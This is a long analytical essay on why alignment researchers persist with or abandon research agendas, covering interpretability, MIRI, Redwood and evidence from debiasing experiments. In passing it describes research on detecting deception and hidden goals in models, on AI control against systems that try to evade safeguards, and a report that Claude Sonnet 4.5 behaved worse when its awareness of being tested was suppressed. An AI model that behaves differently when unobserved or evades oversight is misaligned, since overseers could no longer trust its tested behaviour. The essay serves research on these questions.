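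Hendrycks and Hiscott chose the examples in their article and left out methods that had held up. The article also recommends Hendrycks's own rival agenda, representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns across many neurons. The newsletter copy said that Google DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability as a whole, whereas the copy on the AI Frontiers website correctly names sparse autoencoders. The newsletter's error happens to favour the article's argument. Someone who doubts a whole field for years will eventually be right about some part of it, so to judge Hendrycks's foresight we would need to see how his other predictions turned out.

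For sparse autoencoders, the delay was probably months rather than years. About 17 months passed between the Anthropic paper that started the enthusiasm and the March decision. Researchers needed good autoencoders on a capable chat model before they could run the harmful-request test, and the team released a large set of them in mid-2024. If the team had begun with practical tasks, it might have reached its conclusion half a year sooner. The argument that researchers were too slow is stronger for complete reverse-engineering, because the general objections were years old.

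Nanda's team soon accepted unwelcome evidence once it had some. The delay came earlier, while the team was collecting evidence that could not have been very unwelcome. The psychologists McDiarmid studied readily changed their minds when given a clear result, but Nanda's team had to decide which results to produce. Liking a method could affect that decision without making anyone misread the data.

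### Whether the new standard throws away understanding

Some researchers think that Nanda's team overcorrected. One critic says interpretability research can be judged by whether it reveals something real about how a model works or by whether it improves a practical measure, such as how often a monitor catches deception. Nanda's team hopes to do well on both, but the critic expects the practical measures to dominate because their numbers are easier to read. Studying a model's internals takes extra time and computing power. If reviewers compare that work with only adjusting a prompt, the critic argues, any project that deepens understanding without winning the comparison will be dropped.

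The critic's example is a method in which one language model describes another's internal activity in plain English. Its developers concede that they can't tell which part of the activity led to a given description, and that the describing model might report things that aren't there. The method may do better than others in practical comparisons and still give researchers little knowledge they can rely on.

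The Google DeepMind team had anticipated part of this objection. It argued that a practical task can test understanding. In one such exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked other researchers to find it. The team also accepted that some of the field should do undirected basic science, though its members disagreed about how much. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected to choosing research by its theory of change at all. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply from the same month, argues that the pragmatic and ambitious camps each get something important right and each miss something.

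If the critic is right, the tests of 2024 and 2025 understated the value of sparse autoencoders, and the team would have overcorrected for the error it admitted. The harmful-request test is a poor example of such understatement, though, because the team chose a task on which it expected sparse autoencoders to win.

### The agenda that its holders kept

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, answered the December post with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal defence of the goal that Nanda's team had abandoned. He compares full understanding to a debugger, which lets programmers watch software run step by step instead of guessing from its output. He also argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future systems if researchers know why it works on current ones.

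Gao agrees that research needs good feedback and says that his agenda has it. Researchers can check whether their explanation of a behaviour is complete by disabling everything in the network that the explanation leaves out and seeing whether the behaviour remains. The explanation of one simple behaviour in a well-known 2022 paper used more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500 channels. Gao's group has explained behaviours of similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the group trained new models to be easy to interpret, and Gao concedes that this makes the comparison harder.

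Gao also reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so researchers use weaker ones. He thinks this leaves plenty of room to measure progress, though a sceptic could take it as a sign that the goal is out of reach. One commenter argued that no one could hold enough detail in mind to answer arbitrary questions about a large model, and that anyone who settles for less is really doing pragmatic interpretability. Gao admits that full understanding might be impossible, but defends the work as a big bet that would be very valuable if it succeeded.

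That defence is compatible with an accurate view of the odds, and it has the same form as Kitcher's argument for spreading researchers across methods. Several commenters who like pragmatic work also made it, but it is hard to test. One commenter proposed calling an agenda promising if it could lead to something useful in ten years, perhaps with a great deal of help from AI systems. Nanda's team thinks highly capable AI may arrive much sooner. Two unbiased researchers who disagree about how soon such AI will arrive could therefore make opposite choices, as in the calculation of when Marta should switch.

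In April 2025, a month after the Google DeepMind decision, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years. He feared that systems with the combined ability of "a country of geniuses" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability, aiming to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

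His main evidence was new. Anthropic's researchers had begun to trace chains of features, such as the one from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" when a model named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They had also run the hidden-goal exercise, in which several teams had succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. Part of this evidence was already in doubt, because Marks, who had worked on the exercise, had acknowledged after the Google DeepMind announcement in March that an ordinary search by meaning through the training data also did well at it.

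Many facts about Amodei's position are consistent with bias. He founded Anthropic with Olah, whom he calls a friend, and they made interpretability central to the company from the start. He hoped it would give Anthropic a commercial advantage, and he was hiring for the team. But he disclosed the commercial interest and urged competitors to invest too, which would reduce the advantage. He also acknowledged a gap between the scientific results and their practical use, and set a goal with a date, so people can check whether it was met. The two companies also gave most weight to results from their own laboratories, which were discouraging at Google DeepMind and encouraging at Anthropic. People tend to find their own experiments vivid, and this could explain much of the disagreement even if nobody had a stake in the answer.

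The dispute was still open in 2026. An Oxford group's *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) starts from the problem that many sparse autoencoder features are neither interpretable nor useful. It suggests that researchers may have to rethink the approach, or use ordinary language to question and edit models instead. Those who favour full understanding kept working on it and held a workshop on methods from physics. But in January 2026 researchers published a collection of networks that nobody had yet interpreted, each with fewer than 1,500 parameters, compared with many billions in leading language models.

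### Two organisations that changed direction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit and one of the first organisations to work on alignment, had a harder choice than Nanda's team because it had no obvious alternative to switch to. In 2017 it began several new lines of technical research and kept most of the results private. In December 2020 it reported limited progress and said its research leaders were looking for more promising paths. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication over research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

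MIRI's leaders had worked on alignment for well over a decade, so their public admission of failure after three years is hard to explain as escalation of commitment. Their wider conclusion that nobody can solve alignment in time is easier to suspect, because it would mean MIRI failed due to the difficulty of the problem rather than a poor choice of approach. But MIRI had said for years that the problem was extremely hard, so that conclusion also follows from its earlier beliefs. Because so much of the research is private, outsiders can't judge whether MIRI's failure tells us anything about other people's chances.

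Redwood Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021, changed direction more often. It first tried adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that make a model misbehave and developers train the model on them. It wanted a model that would almost never write a passage in which someone gets hurt. Its researchers first published an upbeat report on the results, and later added a note that its tone had been too positive for such weak results. In September 2022 they wrote that they had fallen "well short" of the target.

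Outside critics were not surprised that Redwood's project failed, because hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade failing to make image classifiers robust in a similar way. They suggested that Redwood could have saved considerable time and money by reading the literature more carefully. Redwood dropped the project fairly quickly rather than clinging to it, but had probably been too hopeful at the start. We would expect this if attachment or selection mainly inflates researchers' initial estimates of a project's chances.

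Redwood then put much of its effort into interpretability. Buck Shlegeris led that research, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. Redwood briefly brought in 30 to 50 junior people to apply its methods, but by early 2023 it was reportedly planning to continue this work for at most six more months. By the end of that year it had published its first paper on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to get around the safeguards. Shlegeris and a colleague have said that after this paper they seriously considered closing Redwood and joining AI companies.

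People who are ready to close their own organisation don't seem to be swayed by sunk costs. Critics praised Redwood's willingness to change direction, but pointed out that several people had lost their jobs as a result. Frequent changes can also reflect bias, because the optimizer's curse makes researchers overrate agendas they haven't tried yet. Redwood's third agenda has lasted, which is some evidence that its leaders weren't simply chasing novelty.

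### What set the timing

The dates below start from the first public sign of doubt, which usually comes later than the private one.

| Agenda | First public doubts | Change of course | Gap | New work available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, sparse autoencoders | January 2025 | March 2025 | 2 months | Other studies of model internals |
| Google DeepMind, full reverse-engineering | March 2025 | December 2025 | 9 months | Tests on newly capable models |
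| Redwood, adversarial training | September 2022 | Late 2022 | About 3 months | Interpretability |
| Redwood, interpretability | Early 2023 | December 2023 | Under a year | AI control |
| MIRI, research begun in 2017 | December 2020 | January 2024 | 3 years | None at first, later policy and communication |

The gaps are short where researchers had other work ready. Nanda's team could keep its employer, colleagues and most of its skills. It also said that new models had made better projects possible, because nobody could study a model's awareness of being tested until models had it. MIRI had no such alternative in 2020. By 2024, after the release of ChatGPT, the public had become much more interested in the risks of AI, and policy work had become more attractive.

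This pattern fits reasonable updating, since a researcher should leave an agenda only when something better is available. It fits bias just as well, because people may be able to admit that a project is failing only once they have another to move to. The drug companies that Guedj and Scharfstein studied raised the same problem. Sunk costs could also explain the order, because MIRI had invested the most years and took the longest. To tell these explanations apart, we would need researchers' private estimates from before and after the alternative appeared. If the estimates fell only afterward, the alternative changed what researchers believed as well as what they did.

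Five changes of course at three organisations are too few to show what is typical. All three had enough money or standing to survive being wrong in public, while an independent researcher in Marta's position might not have. Candid people are also over-represented in the written record. LessWrong's moderators gave the March announcement extra prominence partly because it reported negative results and a change of strategy, so admitting failure can earn respect there. We rarely hear about researchers who left an agenda without explanation, or who lost faith in one and stayed.

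Hindsight affects how we read the cases we have. People now search documents from 2024 for warning signs because the tests of sparse autoencoders went badly. If in a few years an auditor uses a sparse autoencoder to catch a dangerous deception that simpler tools missed, the same documents will seem to show that Google DeepMind gave up too early and Anthropic was right to persist.

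## Controlled tests of ways to reduce the bias

Nanda's team set itself time limits and proxy tasks, but we can't tell from one team's history whether they will help, because nobody knows what the team would have done without them. Experimenters can make that comparison by giving a remedy to some people and withholding it from others. They have tested several kinds of *debiasing*, or practices intended to reduce a systematic error of judgment, though mostly on students and often in a single sitting.

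### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, doubted that trying to be fair would do much to help people read evidence fairly. They proposed that several biases arise because people fail to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. Someone who never thinks of those possibilities already feels fair, so asking her to be fair gives her nothing to do differently.

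Two experiments with 150 students compared a general request to be objective with a more specific one. The first experiment reused the capital punishment studies from 1979, when supporters and opponents had each favoured the study that agreed with them. The experimenters asked some students to be as objective as a judge or juror. They asked others to check, at every step, whether they would have rated a study the same way if identical methods had produced the opposite result. Students asked to be objective still favoured their own side, while those asked to imagine the opposite result largely did not.

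In the second experiment, students had to find out whether a stranger was an extravert. People in this situation tend to ask questions that make almost anyone sound outgoing, such as how the stranger would liven up a party. Students chose more balanced questions when their materials mentioned that the stranger might be an introvert than when they were instructed to be fair.

Kunda's account explains the difference. If people can't see their wishes affecting their judgment, they can't follow an instruction to ignore them. But Marta can ask herself whether she would have checked the age of her colleague's software if her features had won.

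Ignoring a study's result while judging its methods doesn't correct too much, even though Koehler argued that a scientist can reasonably trust a study less when it contradicts her beliefs. If the scientist in the earlier example does this, Bayes' rule still takes her from 80% to 63% after an unwelcome result, which is where she should be, because her earlier belief is counted only once.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested a similar instruction in a study of anchoring, the influence of a first number on later estimates. Car experts who listed arguments against a suggested price for a used car were less influenced by that price. If Marta's colleagues all put their agenda's chances of success at 40%, she could list reasons why 40% is wrong before giving her own figure.

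But the car experts had no stake in the car, the students had not produced the studies they rated, and an experimenter prompted both groups. Marta would have to remember to ask the question herself when she would rather not, and she might sincerely decide that she would have checked the software anyway. She could prevent this by writing down her objections to a comparison's design before she knows the result.

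### Answering to an audience

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments on people who expected to justify their judgments to someone else. Accountability sometimes reduced bias, sometimes had no effect and sometimes made bias worse. It helped most when people learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know and who cared about how they reached a judgment rather than what it was. People who can't guess what an audience wants to hear have to look for weaknesses that anyone might point out. People who know the audience's opinion tend to move towards it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to put extra effort into defending what they did.

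*Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting about advertising copy, attended by account, research and creative staff from advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

Marta's annual report to her funder therefore has most of the wrong features. She knows the funder likes interpretability, she formed her opinion years ago, and the funder will mainly ask what the money produced. She would probably think harder if, before running the next comparison, she had to explain to a reviewer whose views she didn't know how she decides which results count against her agenda.

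Accountability may also make people less generous about their own work. In one series of experiments, students graded their own essays, and gave lower grades if they expected to explain and defend them. Grading your own essay is closer to judging your own research agenda than rating a stranger's study is, but a lower grade isn't necessarily more accurate, since some students may just have wanted to avoid looking vain.

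Having to give reasons doesn't ensure that people use good ones either. Boehne and Paese (2002) asked people to make decisions about an imaginary property development and explain their reasoning to the experimenter. Participants also saw the expected sales price, so they could calculate whether finishing would be profitable. How close the project was to completion still influenced them more than it should have.

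### Limits set before the bad news

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, tested six ways to stop people from putting more money into a failing choice (described in Pala, Vriens and Vennix, *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*). Three of them reduced investment after bad results. People invested less if they set minimum targets in advance and agreed to change policy if they missed them, if they expected others to judge how they made the decision, or if the experimenters made failure less threatening.

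The other three techniques did not help. Writing out the advantages and disadvantages of each option made no difference, so thinking longer was not enough. People became more committed when told that others would judge them on how their first investment turned out. This would fit the idea that people persist to avoid admitting a mistake, because someone judged on an outcome has a reason to continue until it improves.

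The process accountability result has not replicated. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one replication, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and records it as failed. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could and found no effect, then found none again in a larger experiment with a stronger form of accountability. *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse* (Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt, 2023) reports two experiments that also found no effect of process or outcome accountability on people's reluctance to accept losses.

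*Process Accountability, Information Search, Time* argues that process accountability makes people search for information more evenly, but that this takes time to affect their decisions. This could explain why two careful experiments failed to find an effect, since a short experiment might miss it. The hypothesis is reasonable, but a funder who relied on it would be counting on an effect that those experiments did not find.

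Those replications tested only accountability, not minimum targets. A minimum target is a *stopping rule*, a condition set in advance under which people drop or review a project. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, William Boulding and colleagues (1997) tested stopping rules and other aids on senior executives, who tended strongly to stay with failing new products. Better information helped little, because the executives distorted it to make the launch look more successful than it was. Rules that the executives set for themselves at launch also did little, which contradicts Simonson and Staw. According to Pala and colleagues' summary, giving the executives a fixed rule or having someone else make the later decision worked better.

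The two experiments differed in too many ways for us to be sure why self-imposed rules helped in one and not the other. People who write their own rule may make it lenient, or later decide that their case is an exception. If Marta promises to leave interpretability when her features lose "a fair comparison", she can still decide what is fair. She would have less freedom to interpret the rule if a colleague wrote it and specified the task, the software version and the margin.

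A strict rule also ends some good projects. Suppose a funder supports ten promising agendas and ten unpromising ones, and sets each a first-year target. If 30% of the promising agendas and 80% of the unpromising ones miss their targets, the rule would end three good agendas and eight bad ones. The funder could instead review agendas that miss their targets, but then someone has to judge the reasons for missing them.

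Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested two common prescriptions in a working organisation. They found conditional support for giving the later decision to someone other than the person who made the first, but none for lowering the risk attached to failure, although Simonson and Staw's experiment did support that. The benefit of a new decision-maker may not last. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) found no evidence in their first experiment that the effect of changing who is responsible was stable over time. A new manager who decides to continue becomes responsible for that decision, and may be as reluctant to reverse it as the previous manager was to reverse the first.

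Pala and colleagues tried to help people understand why a strategy was failing. They asked business students to imagine being directors of a supermarket chain who supported a discounting strategy. The students first invested an average of about €760,000 out of a possible €1 million. After bad results, some received a list of important factors affecting the business, others received a diagram showing how the factors influenced one another, and the rest received no help. Students without help then invested an average of €624,000, those with the list €489,000, and those with the diagram €433,000.

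The diagram group invested significantly less than the group without help. The evidence that the list reduced investment was weaker, and the two aids did not differ reliably. The results cover only 116 of the 168 students who took part. If they carry over to alignment, drawing a theory of change as boxes and arrows might help a researcher little more than listing what it depends on. Nobody knew the right amount to invest in the imaginary supermarket, so the experiment shows that the aids made students more cautious, but not that their decisions improved.

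### Training people to notice bias

A researcher could apply good training to every decision, without a funder or a rule to restrain her, but she would have to recognise the problem outside the classroom. Early courses improved reasoning about the kinds of problem they taught. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) reports that the benefits often failed to carry over to new problems unless the training was extensive or people knew they were being tested. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of weather forecasters who judge the chance of rain well but are overconfident about general knowledge. People often fail to see that an unfamiliar problem has the same structure as one they have practised.

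In the first experiment by Morewedge and colleagues, 243 people in Pittsburgh either watched a 30-minute training video or played a training computer game for about an hour. Both covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot and the habit of blaming people's character for what their circumstances made them do. In the game, players search for a missing neighbour and make decisions designed to bring out each bias. After each level, they see how biased they were, learn ways to avoid the biases and practise on new problems.

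Players' scores on tests of the three biases fell by 46% immediately and were still 35% lower two months later. Video viewers' scores were 19% lower immediately and 20% lower after two months. The game reduced confirmation bias by 1.09 standard deviations at first and 0.58 after two months, and players also improved on types of problem that the game had not taught. However, the study had no untrained group, so part of the improvement may have come from having taken a similar test before. The comparison between the game and the video is more reliable, because Morewedge and colleagues assigned people to them at random.

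The video was better than the game at teaching people to recognise biases. On a 100-point test of this skill, viewers' scores rose from 35 to 69 and players' from 36 to 59. Yet the players became less biased than the viewers, so being able to name a bias is a poor measure of whether someone avoids it. The findings on psychologists who considered themselves experts on confirmation bias also suggest this.

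Sellier and colleagues then tested whether the game affected decisions when nobody mentioned bias. They offered it to business students in Paris, who signed up for sessions over 20 days. Later, in an ordinary class, the students solved a case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. They had to decide whether a racing team should compete on a cold day. One graph showed the temperatures at which the team's engine had failed, and a second showed the temperatures of races without a failure. Only someone who compared the two graphs could see that the engine was almost certain to fail.

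Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. Sellier and colleagues report that students who had played were 29% less likely to race, which was the wrong choice, but the reduction calculated from these percentages is 19%. The observed difference is 13 percentage points, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 24.

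The students chose their own training sessions, so the early players may have been better decision-makers. They scored somewhat higher on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers, but neither that test nor grades predicted who would race. The gap in decisions to race was also at least as large among students who trained within three days of the case. Selection therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though Sellier and colleagues did not preregister their analysis.

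Whether the benefit lasts is less clear. Of the 57 students who had trained more than six weeks earlier, 63.2% chose to race. Sellier and colleagues could not distinguish this rate from the 56.8% among recently trained students, but the group is also too small to distinguish reliably from the untrained students.

Trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, versus 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it. If their written reasons reflect how they decided, training made them less eager to build a case for racing but did little to make them look for objections. They may also have written the reasons to justify a choice they had already made.

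Other evidence of transfer is scarce. In a 2021 review, Hans Korteling and colleagues found only 12 studies that adequately tested whether the effects of training lasted at least two weeks, and only one that tested transfer to a different setting. The racing case was easier to learn from than an alignment agenda, because it had a correct answer. The students had also held their hypothesis for less than an hour. No one has shown that the game would help Marta doubt an idea she has built four years of work on.

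### Paying for accuracy

In 2023, Benjamin Enke and colleagues tested whether paying people for correct answers reduces reasoning errors, as it should if people reason badly because they don't care enough about the truth. They gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi problems known to produce errors, including Wason's card puzzle. Some students earned nothing for correct answers, some earned a normal laboratory payment and some could earn more than a month's income. The largest payments made students spend 40% longer on their answers but improved those answers only slightly or not at all.

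These students mostly had no reason to prefer a wrong answer, so the experiment tested errors of thinking rather than motivated reasoning. Payment can have a larger effect when people give answers they don't believe, as in the earlier studies where it reduced partisan bias about published facts.

Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to be accurate but doesn't teach them how. Morewedge and colleagues point out that higher incentives can even increase bias if people correct themselves with the wrong method. A funder also can't pay Marta for correct forecasts of risk reduction, because no one will be able to check them. A funder could pay for forecasts that resolve within a year, such as whether her features will beat a simple classifier on a named task. These payments could discourage deliberate overselling, but they would do less to correct an estimate she sincerely believes.

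### Imagining that the project has failed

In a *premortem*, people imagine that their project has already failed and list the reasons. Gary Klein, who popularised the method, wrote in a 2007 article that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. He credited the finding to a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington.

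Participants in their experiments explained imaginary events, and they gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when they treated an event as certain. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference. The technique may therefore help people think of more ways for a plan to fail, but the experiments did not measure whether the reasons were correct, and a long list can still omit the real cause. Marta could name twelve ways for interpretability to fail and remain just as confident if she has an answer ready for each.

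Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested how a premortem affects confidence in a plan in 2010. They asked 178 people to evaluate a plan for handling a flu epidemic and rate their confidence in it. Some then did a premortem, while others used a different method, such as listing pros and cons or only the cons. Confidence fell most after the premortem.

Lowering someone's confidence is an improvement only if they were overconfident. Suppose Marta assesses ten projects, five of which will succeed, and gives each an 80% chance. Her average score, calculated like the NeurIPS authors' as the squared distance from the outcome, is 0.34, where lower is better. If a premortem brings every estimate down to 60%, her score improves to 0.26. But if she had started at 50%, with a score of 0.25, the same 20-point drop would worsen it to 0.29. Neither drop would help her tell which five projects to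 abandon.

A more informative experiment would have people evaluate plans that had already succeeded or failed elsewhere, without telling them which plans had failed. If premortems improve judgment, confidence should fall more for the plans that failed.

### Assigned critics and sincere ones

A group can also ask one member, a *devil's advocate*, to argue against its plan and raise objections that others haven't considered or don't want to mention. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate had criticised an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation alone. Schwenk also suggested that the method could reduce escalation of commitment, but Pala and colleagues report that his experiments only marginally supported this.

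Critics seem to be more useful when they sincerely disagree. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared sincere dissenters with people playing devil's advocate. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of three kinds of devil's advocate. In related work, Nemeth and her colleagues found that a devil's advocate could prompt people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. People who know the critic is playing a part may see no need to reconsider, and may feel they have already considered the other side.

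If this result carries over, Marta's group would learn more by inviting the colleague who ran the comparison than by asking one of her students to argue against sparse autoencoders for an afternoon. The student would also have reason to go easy on a supervisor. But a sincere critic may have a rival agenda. The experiments also measured how well groups solved problems, not how accurately they forecast the success of their own work, so a group may come up with better ideas after hearing a dissenter and still overrate its chances of success.

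### How the remedies compare

The experimenters used different measures, so the effects in the table are not directly comparable. In the training row, an effect of 1 means a change of one standard deviation.

| Remedy | Bias addressed | Size of effect | Durability | Tested on experts judging their own work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite | Biased reading of evidence, anchoring | Larger than that of telling people to be fair | Not measured | No, though car experts valued a car |
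| Accountability for process | Escalation, flattering self-ratings | Helped in 1992; no effect on escalation in two 2021 experiments | Not established | No, though students graded their own essays |
| Minimum targets or stopping rules | Escalation | Self-set rules helped in one study and did little in another; fixed rules worked better | Not established | No, though executives judged imaginary products |
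| A new decision-maker | Escalation | Helped in some tests | No evidence of stability in one 2022 experiment | Partly, in one working organisation |
| Softer cost of failure | Escalation | Helped in 1992; no support in a field test | Not established | Partly, in one working organisation |
| List or diagram of causes | Escalation | 22% or 31% less invested than without help | Not measured | No |
| Training game | Confirmation bias, bias blind spot | 1.09 for confirmation bias; 13 points fewer wrong choices in a business case | 0.58 after two months | No |
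| Very large payments | Errors of reasoning | Slight or none | Not measured | No |
| Premortem | Overconfidence in a plan | Larger fall in confidence than other methods; accuracy unknown | Not measured | No |
| Devil's advocate | Uncritical agreement | Better than an unchallenged expert, worse than a sincere dissenter | Not measured | No |

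## Outside critics, red teams and stopping rules in practice

Most of the debiasing experiments lasted about an hour, and participants had nothing to lose from their choices. Banks, drug companies and research groups have tried similar remedies on real decisions, and some have kept records for years. These records are harder to interpret than the experiments because organisations usually change several things at once. There are figures on what happened after organisations replaced the person who decides or changed what they reward. Researchers who have got opponents to work together have also recorded whether anyone changed their mind. There seem to be no such figures for the practices that alignment researchers have proposed for themselves, including the exercise described next.

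### Red-teaming a theory of change

*Red-teaming a theory of change* means asking people to find the steps where the claimed route to impact fails. Suppose Marta claims that finding deceptive features inside a model will prevent the deployment of a deceptive one. She and a critic first agree to consider a situation in which a developer has trained a model that deceives its users and ordinary tests have missed it. This excludes cases where her tools would add nothing because another method had already caught the problem. Marta then writes out the steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

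| Step | Marta | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The deception produces a distinctive pattern in the model's internal activity | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Marta's tools pick out that pattern | 60% | 30% |
| 3. Auditors use the tools on the model before its release | 80% | 80% |
| 4. The auditors believe the warning and don't dismiss it as a false alarm | 70% | 70% |
| 5. The developer holds the model back | 75% | 75% |
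| All five | 20% | 10% |

The critic attacks step 2 because it has the lowest probability. He points out that researchers have mostly tested such tools on deception they had planted themselves. A feature that responds when a model lies may also respond to any story about a liar. And Marta's features have just done worse than a simple classifier on an easier task. He halves her estimate for step 2, which halves the overall probability.

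The critic should attack the step whose estimate could be wrong by the largest factor, which isn't always the step with the lowest probability. The steps multiply, so halving any of them halves the total. Marta has thought about step 2 for four years, so her 60% might really be 30%, but it probably isn't 5%. She wrote down 75% for step 5 in a few seconds, and she knows little about how executives decide. Anthropic's researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to show that it behaved worse when they suppressed its awareness of being tested, and the company still released it. The misbehaviour may have been too mild to justify holding the model back, but the case shows that the developer still decides what to do about a warning. If step 5 has only a 25% chance, the critic's total falls from 10% to about 3%.

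A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) suggest deciding which doubts to tackle first by ranking them on how much each lowers confidence in the conclusion, whether it breaks the logic of the argument, how likely it is to hold up, and how much work it would take to resolve. On those criteria the critic might well begin with step 5, because Marta could learn something about it in a week by asking people at AI companies what they would do.

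### Rescuing the conclusion with new routes

Marta replies that her work could help in ways other than audits. Researchers could use her features to learn which kinds of training produce deception, so that developers could avoid them. Her results could also persuade a regulator to require inspections of models' internals. She gives each of the three routes, including audits, a 10% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Marta has accepted a serious objection and become more confident than she was before hearing it.

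Adding more arguments for a safety claim can be legitimate. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a safety case in which seven components all had to hold. They found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each component. They suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might make the target easier to reach.

Marta's three routes aren't very different, however, because they all need steps 1 and 2. On the critic's figures, those steps have a 24% chance of both succeeding, so adding more such routes can't raise the total above that. If the tools work, each route has a 42% chance, and the total is 0.24 × (1 − 0.58³), or 19%. The critic then asks Marta to break the two new routes into steps, as she did for the first. She notices that the regulator would need legal powers it doesn't have, and that developers might not change a profitable way of training.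 She cuts her estimate for each new route to 3%, and the total drops to 13%.

A group can guard against this by having the defender list every route before the criticism starts. She can still add routes later, but she should break each one into steps and report the total with and without it. Marta would then report a 10% chance through audits, or 13% if she counts routes she thought of while defending her agenda.

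The critic can distort the result too. He could replace step 5 with four smaller steps: the warning reaches the executives, they understand it, the board supports them, and a rival's release doesn't change their minds. If Marta gives each an 85% chance, their combined probability is 52%, down from 75% for the original step. People seldom give a step a probability close to 100%, so a critic can lower almost any estimate by splitting it into more steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has called this the multiple-stage fallacy. The two sides can reduce the problem by agreeing on the steps before anyone assigns numbers. They can also write down an overall guess first, and if it differs widely from the product, at least one of the two is wrong.

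Nobody has tested whether this exercise makes forecasts more accurate. It lowered Marta's forecast from 20% to 13%, but as with premortems, a lower number isn't necessarily more accurate. Its more certain benefit is that Marta and the critic now know what they disagree about. They could settle part of that disagreement with a blind test, in which a third person trains several models, makes some deceptive in ways that neither Marta nor the critic has seen, and asks Marta to identify the deceptive ones.

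### Inviting criticism from outside

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers involve "safety-case red-teamers" from outside the company. They argue that a developer's staff have blind spots about their own system, and that people explicitly tasked with finding flaws can counter the team's biases. The recommendation is reasonable, but they did not test it by comparing safety cases with and without outside critics. A critic hired by the developer may also want to be hired again. In laboratory groups, a person who sincerely disagreed was more useful than one who had only accepted the role of critic.

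In 2022 organisers in the effective altruism movement ran an open prize contest for criticism of the movement's ideas and projects. They received more than 300 entries and awarded about $120,000. One of the top prizes went to Jennifer Lin's review of an influential forecast of when AI would transform the world. The contest produced criticism, but grants or research plans that changed because of it are much harder to find. The judges rewarded good writing and argument, and no funder had to respond. The organisers could have learned more by asking a few funders to record their estimates before and after reading the winning entries.

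### Changing who decides

A funder who can't correct a researcher's judgment can give the decision to someone else. Banks are a natural place to test this. Executives decide when to admit that a loan has gone bad, first by making a provision, which sets money aside for the expected loss, and later by writing the loan off. An executive who approved the loan has a motive to delay both steps.

*Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. Turnover among senior executives predicted both provisions for loan losses and write-offs of bad loans, but neither predicted turnover. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that the executives had lost their jobs because of bad loans.

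But new executives may admit losses for reasons other than honesty. They can blame their predecessors, and a large loss in the first few months makes later profits look better. A board may also appoint a new executive because it already wants a stricter policy.

Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri (2019), in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, removed the last of these problems by studying government-owned banks in India, where chief executives retire at 60, so the timing of a change doesn't depend on the state of the loans. Across 79 changes, provisions relative to income rose by 8.5% in the new executive's first quarter, and lending fell by about 7% over the transition year. The extra provisions predicted later bad loans, so the new executives weren't just moving losses around in the accounts. However, the bank's shares fell by 1.7% around the first results under the new executive, whereas in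 earlier studies investors had reacted well when a bank revealed the truth about its loans. Nor did lending fall because the new executives ended loans that their predecessors had kept alive to hide losses. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that newcomers were protecting themselves from blame for loans they knew little about.

A new head of Marta's group could close the agenda for the same reason. She would share the blame if she kept it and it failed, whereas nobody would find out whether a closed agenda would have worked. Replacing the decision-maker removes an attachment but may add excessive caution, which would be harder to detect in alignment than at a bank, where borrowers eventually repay or default. A funder could ask the outgoing and incoming heads to write down separate estimates of the agenda's prospects before either knows what will happen to it.

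An organisation could also keep the same manager and supervise her more closely. McNamara (2002) cites an experiment by Susan Kirby and Mark Davis in which more monitoring reduced escalation. But if the extra monitoring starts only when a manager reports trouble, she has a reason not to report it. Reviews on fixed dates would avoid this.

### Changing what is rewarded

From 2005 to 2010, the British-Swedish drug company AstraZeneca let through drugs that other companies would have stopped. According to BioPharma Dive, 59% of its drugs passed the first phase of trials, against 48% for the industry, but only 15% passed the second, against 29%.

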